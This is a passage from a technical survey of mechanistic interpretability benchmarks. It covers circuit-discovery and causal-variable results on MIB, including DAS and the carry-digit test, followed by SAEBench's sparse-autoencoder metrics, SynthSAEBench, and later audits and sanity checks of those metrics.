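The two EAP-IG rows differ in whether the method averages gradients between two inputs or between two sets of internal activations. The inputs version did best on average across MIB's tasks. On the known circuit, it only tied with information flow routes, which compares vectors without intervening on the model and has a far worse CMD. When EAP used average values instead of values from a second input, it did worse on CMD but slightly better on AUROC. Mueller and colleagues expected the CMD result, because CMD replaces activations with values from a second input and so favours methods that do the same. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*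 (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that changing the type of ablation can reverse a ranking.

Exact edge patching has the most puzzling result. It swaps each edge separately and measures the actual effect, which EAP only estimates, and it has the best CMD on GPT-2. Yet its AUROC of 0.28 means that it usually ranked false edges above true ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is slow, and note that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many edges change together. Neither reason seems sufficient, because too few examples should push a ranking towards chance rather than well below it, and EAP scored 0.73 even though it also treats edges separately.

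Plain EAP scored slightly higher here than one version of EAP-IG, although it came last in Gupta and colleagues' comparison. Like Tan and colleagues' rerun, this suggests that plain EAP's rank depends on the models tested. MIB's AUROC column is based on a single network, so it can't establish the order either. The faithfulness scores come from other models, so differences between the models, rather than the metrics, may explain some of the disagreement between the columns.

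### Later results on the circuit track

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight circuit methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a learned edge mask. On IOI in GPT-2, this ensemble reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG on inputs and 2.30 for exact edge patching. Its CMD was 0.03, the same as EAP-IG's. Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so the ensemble's gain came from circuits that favoured the correct answer more strongly than the model does.

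Another team discarded edges whose estimated effect changed sign between data samples. This method's CMD was 0.02 or lower on IOI in GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, where plain EAP scored 0.09. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best. They do not report AUROC on the known circuit for any of the new methods, so it is unclear whether the methods that improved faithfulness also found more accurate circuits.

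The organisers left the leaderboards open, and work in 2026 still used the two metrics. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) shows why a claim to lead on MIB means little unless it names the metric. The paper compares its own method with another newer method on twelve combinations of model and task. The other method had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits exceeded the full model's performance. But the paper's own method had the higher total of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations, at 9.1 against 1.0.

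### MIB's variable track

The second track tests whether a method can locate a causal variable. It includes RAVEL's cities, and for other tasks Mueller and colleagues wrote small algorithms with named variables. Their algorithm for addition has a variable for the carried digit. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25 but replaces the carry with the one from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the IIA over many such pairs.

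The multiple-choice algorithm first finds the position of the correct answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the correct colour is option D in the first question, while in the second it comes third and has the letter F. Swapping in the second question's position should make the model answer C, the letter of the third option in the first question. Swapping in the second question's letter should make it answer F.

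The table shows IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position, Gemma-2 | Position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Masked SAE features | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

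On the answer letter, DAS averaged 95% in Gemma-2 and 94% in Llama-3.1. Masked neurons reached 84% and 86%, and masked SAE features reached 73% and 80%. The best-layer scores are less informative for this variable because the vector at the last token of the last layer determines the next word, so copying all of it will transfer the answer.

Averaged over layers, masked neurons scored 1 to 14 points higher than SAE features in all 16 comparisons across the multiple-choice, science, arithmetic and city tasks. This is stronger evidence than RAVEL's, because Mueller and colleagues selected neurons and SAE features by the same procedure and added the SAE's reconstruction error back after each swap. They used publicly available SAEs, so better SAEs might do well. The multiple-choice task also had only about 100 training examples, which may be too few to choose among many thousands of features.

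Other unsupervised methods may be more competitive. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into regions, each with its own centre and a few directions of variation. On MIB's city and multiple-choice tasks, this method outperformed SAEs and beat masked neurons in five of eight comparisons. It often came close to DAS, although it learned its regions without labels.

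### What a low score on the carry means

Every method did poorly on the carry. Gemma-2's results were at chance, and Llama-3.1 showed only faint signs of success. As with country and language in RAVEL, either the models don't use the variable or the methods missed it. Mueller and colleagues consider both possibilities, noting that DAS would miss the carry if the models represent it non-linearly.

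Part of the apparent success in Llama-3.1 was probably false. For half of the tests, Mueller and colleagues chose pairs of sums that differed in the carry but had the same tens digits, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 92 to 82, but so would copying the tens digit of the second answer, which is also 82. DAS did well on these pairs in the middle layers but failed completely on random pairs, where copying the carry and copying the tens digit can give different answers. With 17 + 25 and 30 + 47, for example, copying the carry gives 32 and copying the tens digit gives 72.

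Good results on multiple choice show that DAS can work in these models, but they don't show that it would find a carry if there were one. A direct test would be to run DAS on a network trained to contain a carry, as InterpBench's models are trained to contain known algorithms. If DAS found the carry there, its failure in Llama-3.1 would be stronger evidence that Llama-3.1 adds numbers in another way.

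### When the method trains on the score

DAS trains on the same kind of intervention that MIB scores, so its lead over unsupervised methods is unsurprising. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a reference level for those methods. Testing on new data reduces the risk that DAS scores highly only because it memorised examples, but a sufficiently flexible featurizer could still score highly by learning to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

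This became a practical concern in the 2025 competition, where one team added non-linear functions to DAS. The simpler version of the team's method raised the average IIA on Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70% for a city's country, from 75% to 84% for its continent and from 63% to 72% for its language. On the carry it scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that such featurizers might find variables the model doesn't contain, and call for more controls.

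Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, some featurizer gives a perfect IIA for any algorithm on any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer's activations still determine the original input and that, for every required output, some activation produces it. A flexible enough featurizer can then compute the algorithm's answer from the activations and supply an activation that produces this answer, whatever the network normally does.

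They also tested this on IOI with Pythia models, where a non-linear featurizer reached an IIA of 100% even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. The test examples were separate from the training examples, so ordinary held-out data didn't expose the problem. IIA was low when the test examples also used names that had not appeared in training. RAVEL's new entities and MIB's private IOI data, which contains new names, provide this stricter test. But the team with the non-linear featurizers submitted nothing for IOI.

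Linear featurizers such as DAS are less vulnerable. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only once the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. They sometimes exceeded it, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task. Running the competition's featurizers on Llama-3.1 with random weights would show how much of their improvement comes from the featurizers themselves.

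## SAEBench: scoring sparse autoencoders, and checking the scores

RAVEL and MIB compare SAEs with other methods on a few labelled variables. But an SAE has thousands of latents, and nobody has a list of the features they should match in a trained language model. Developers therefore rely on proxy metrics to judge whether a new design is an improvement. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) collects eight of these metrics and applies them to more than 200 SAEs.

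### Why good reconstruction is not enough

Most papers on new SAEs report how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reserve one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1, but only by memorising them.

Sparsity can also distort latents through feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has one latent for tokens that start with S and another for the token "short". Since "short" always starts with S, activating both is redundant. The SAE can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leave the general latent off, which lowers L0 without changing the reconstruction. The "starts with S" latent might then fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, and a researcher who looked only at its activations could easily overlook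 the gaps.

The seven architectures in the study differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The original ReLU SAE uses the penalty described earlier, and P-annealing SAEs modify that penalty. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Gated SAEs change the structure of the encoder.

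Matryoshka SAEs also change what the latents have to reconstruct. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, for example the first 128 latents, the first 512 and so on:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h - \hat h_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat h_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The smallest dictionary has to do without specific latents such as "short", so a general latent that stayed silent on "short" would increase its error. This should discourage absorption.

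### The eight metrics

The first metric, loss recovered, measures reconstruction by its effect on the language model. If $H$ is the model's next-token prediction loss, the score is

$$\frac{H_{\text{SAE}} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the normal loss, $H_{\text{SAE}}$ the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ the loss when zeros replace it. With losses of 2, 2.4 and 10, the score is 0.95.

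In the automated interpretability metric, a language model describes a latent from passages that activate it, and a judge uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages also activate it. Ten of the 14 are random, so if none of those ten activates the latent, a judge that always answers "no" is right 71% of the time. The RAVEL metric swaps latents chosen by a learned mask and scores the result much as RAVEL does. The unlearning metric suppresses latents that are active on biology texts and measures how far accuracy falls on questions about dangerous biology while the model's accuracy elsewhere stays above 99%.

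Sparse probing tests whether a single latent tracks a concept that people have labelled, such as positive sentiment. It averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text and picks the latent whose average differs most between texts with and without the concept. It then trains a simple classifier on that latent alone and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts. SAEBench does this for 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, using one, two and five latents.

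The absorption metric uses first letters. For each letter, a classifier trained on the model's activations gives a direction $p$ that represents "starts with S", for example. Sparse probing then identifies the main latents for that letter. On tokens where these latents account for only part of the activation along $p$, the metric calculates how much of the SAE's representation comes from other latents:

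$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} z_i\, d_i \cdot p}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 and the "short" latent contributes 3, absorption on that token is 0.75. SAEBench averages over tokens and reports one minus the result, so a higher score is better.

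### Removing a concept: SCR and TPP

Karvonen and colleagues designed two new metrics to test whether a small group of latents contains a whole concept and nothing else. Both set latents to zero, which removes the concept only if the researcher has found all of its latents. Setting a few latents to extreme values, by contrast, can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many latents.

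Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. One version uses short biographies and trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers then find the latents most closely associated with gender, set them to zero and test the classifier on biographies in which gender and profession are unrelated:

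$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

If the biased classifier is 60% accurate, a classifier trained on profession alone is 90% accurate, and zeroing the gender latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 75%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. It trains a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect and dentist, and finds the latents most relevant to each. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the classifier for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ have been set to zero. Then

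$$\mathrm{TPP} = \underset{i}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \underset{i \neq j}{\mathrm{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

If zeroing each class's latents costs its own classifier 20 percentage points and the others 2, the score is 0.18.

### Results for 200 SAEs

The SAEs were trained on activations from one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. At L0 values between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better, so a developer who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected Matryoshka SAEs.

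The lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and the advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts less clearly. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and interpretability. They also worsened absorption in every architecture, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the metrics into one score because any weighting would be arbitrary. The metrics differ in scale and noise, and users have different priorities. In one of their control experiments, SAEs trained on a Pythia-1B model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the trained model, which may indicate a problem with the metric. They caution against comparing the two scores, because the classifiers were less accurate on the random model to begin with.

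### SynthSAEBench: activations made from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, created artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. Like Tracr, this supplies a correct answer by construction, but there is no network to explain, only vectors to take apart. Each activation takes four steps:

1. The generator decides which features fire. The most common has a base probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to fire together.
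2. It enforces a hierarchy. Of the features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, which imitate chains such as animal, dog and golden retriever. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and no two children of the same parent fire together.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, usually around 4 or 5. A stronger parent makes its child stronger.
4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector.

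In symbols, $h = \sum_i c_i f_i + b$, where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it is off) and $b$ is the constant. About 34 features are active at a time. The SAE trains on $h$ alone. It has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs trained on real models also have fewer latents than the models have features.

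Two scores measure recovery. Matched cosine similarity pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs. A score of 1 means that every latent points exactly along its feature. F1 treats each latent as a detector for its feature and combines precision $P$, the share of its firings that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of the feature's appearances that it catches:

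$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best SAEs, again Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract.

Several findings from language models reappeared. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best despite poor reconstruction, JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally, and a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, subtracting each contribution before choosing the next. They again combined excellent reconstruction with poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, their reconstruction improved but both of their recovery scores fell.

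These matches make the artificial data more credible, but they don't show that real activations have the same structure. The benchmark includes a hierarchy by design, which suits Matryoshka SAEs. The benchmark also assumes that every feature is a fixed linear direction, which may not hold for all concepts in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present it as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

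### An audit of the metrics

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) tested six of the metrics in the SAEBench software. It left out unlearning and absorption, and included a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin had co-written both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the criticism comes from one of SAEBench's own developers, but the audit also relies on Chanin's own artificial data to judge the metrics.

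The first test measured noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Chanin used the spread $s$ of the five scores to calculate the smallest score difference between two SAEs that a single run of each can establish with 95% confidence, which is about $3.93s$. The second test followed four SAEs through training. The third test correlated sparse probing, SCR and TPP scores with matched cosine similarity across 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench. A correlation of 1 means that a metric and matched cosine similarity rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse order. The third test left out automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real text or a real language model.

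| Metric (latents used or removed) | Average score | Smallest reliable difference | Trend during training | Correlation with known quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets (5) | 0.800 | 0.008 | Rises | – |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets (1) | 0.722 | 0.035 | Rises | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| SCR (10) | 0.174 | 0.031 | Falls for 2 of 4 SAEs | 0.65 |
| SCR (500) | 0.351 | 0.086 | Falls | −0.64 |
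| TPP (10) | 0.025 | about 0.04 | Rises | −0.03 |
| TPP (500) | 0.345 | 0.039 | Falls | 0.60 |

TPP did badly at its standard setting of 10 latents. The smallest reliable difference was larger than the average score, and the correlation with known quality was close to zero. SCR correlated fairly well with quality at 10 latents, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.64). A good SAE may keep a concept in one or two latents, so removing hundreds would mostly destroy other information. The negative correlation may not hold for larger SAEs, because 500 latents are 12% of a synthetic SAE but less than 1% of an SAE with 65,000.

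A falling score during training is weaker evidence against a metric, because training improves reconstruction and could make an SAE worse at separating concepts. But during training, TPP rose for all four SAEs when 10 latents were removed and fell for all four when 50 were, so the direction of change depends on the number removed, which has no obvious correct value. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 for their main results because a person can inspect that many latents by hand.

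Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP and considers the 113-dataset version of sparse probing the most reliable metric. It averages out more noise by using more datasets, and it tunes each classifier more carefully. The synthetic test could check only the general method of sparse probing, since artificial activations have no text to classify. The test also showed that SAEs can easily score near the maximum on sparse probing. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 99% for almost every trained SAE, even though their matched cosine similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

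Small design changes were hard to detect with any metric. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, each from three random seeds, and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores differed reliably between variants, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction and latent use. The other three were RAVEL's main score and two settings of the probing test on 113 datasets.

Dropping SCR and TPP removes two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka SAEs led in 2025. Their lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing remains, and the synthetic results also support it. But SCR and TPP detect a fault that some other metrics miss. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions so that each latent had the wrong one, its SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores fell sharply. Its sparse probing and automated interpretability scores barely changed, because those metrics use only the encoder.

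### Partly random autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder directions frozen at random values, to see how well the SAEs would score without learning that part. In a softer version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

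In the paper's headline comparison, partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing (the RAVEL metric). Each of the partly random scores comes from a different baseline, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on all three metrics. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an L0 of 160.

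| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random | Decoder random | Encoder random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Across layers and models, trained SAEs were better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. But the differences are small for such a severe restriction. Karvonen and colleagues had already scored 0.65 on single-latent probing with one raw dimension of the residual stream and no SAE, which leaves little room to separate good SAEs from bad ones.

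The softer baseline is only partly random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowers that maximum from 0.6 to about 0.3. When Korznikov and colleagues did this, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

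Chanin calls these results complementary to the audit, which included a stricter control, an SAE whose encoder and decoder were both random. It scored well below a trained SAE on all six metrics, for example 0.29 against 0.70 on RAVEL. The metrics can therefore distinguish a trained SAE from one that has learned nothing, but they still give high scores to one that has learned only half of what it should. Even the random SAE scored 0.74 on sparse probing with five latents, against 0.86 for the trained one, and Chanin warns that a user could mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

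### Why two synthetic tests disagree

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four architectures recovered 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the matched cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.79 on SynthSAEBench, because the two scores measure different things.

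Korznikov and colleagues measure the share of all features that an SAE recovers, so every missed feature lowers the result. SynthSAEBench averages similarity over the 4,096 features paired with a latent and ignores the other 12,288. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 also enters that average as 0.6, even if the match is too poor to count as recovery.

Korznikov and colleagues' task is also harder. Their rarest features fire about three times in a million samples, and their directions overlap more. The average similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench, while the same formula gives more than 0.3 for 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. But their features fire independently and have no hierarchy. In a simpler version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered three out of 3,200. TopK did not keep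 this advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one.

### Whether two training runs find the same features

If SAEs discover a model's real features, two SAEs trained on the same model should find largely the same ones. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their features.

SAEBench scores are a poor measure of whether an SAE has learned the same features as one trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. In a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict one-to-one match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Yet scores for reconstruction,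 sparse probing and TPP were close to the reference SAE's at 5 million tokens, and some other scores were higher with less data.

Features with low agreement between runs may not be noise. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and cluster in small subspaces that recur between runs. Different runs may therefore find the same subspace but divide it into different directions. In that case, a researcher could trust the subspace, but not a claim that a particular latent in it is a unit of the model's computation.
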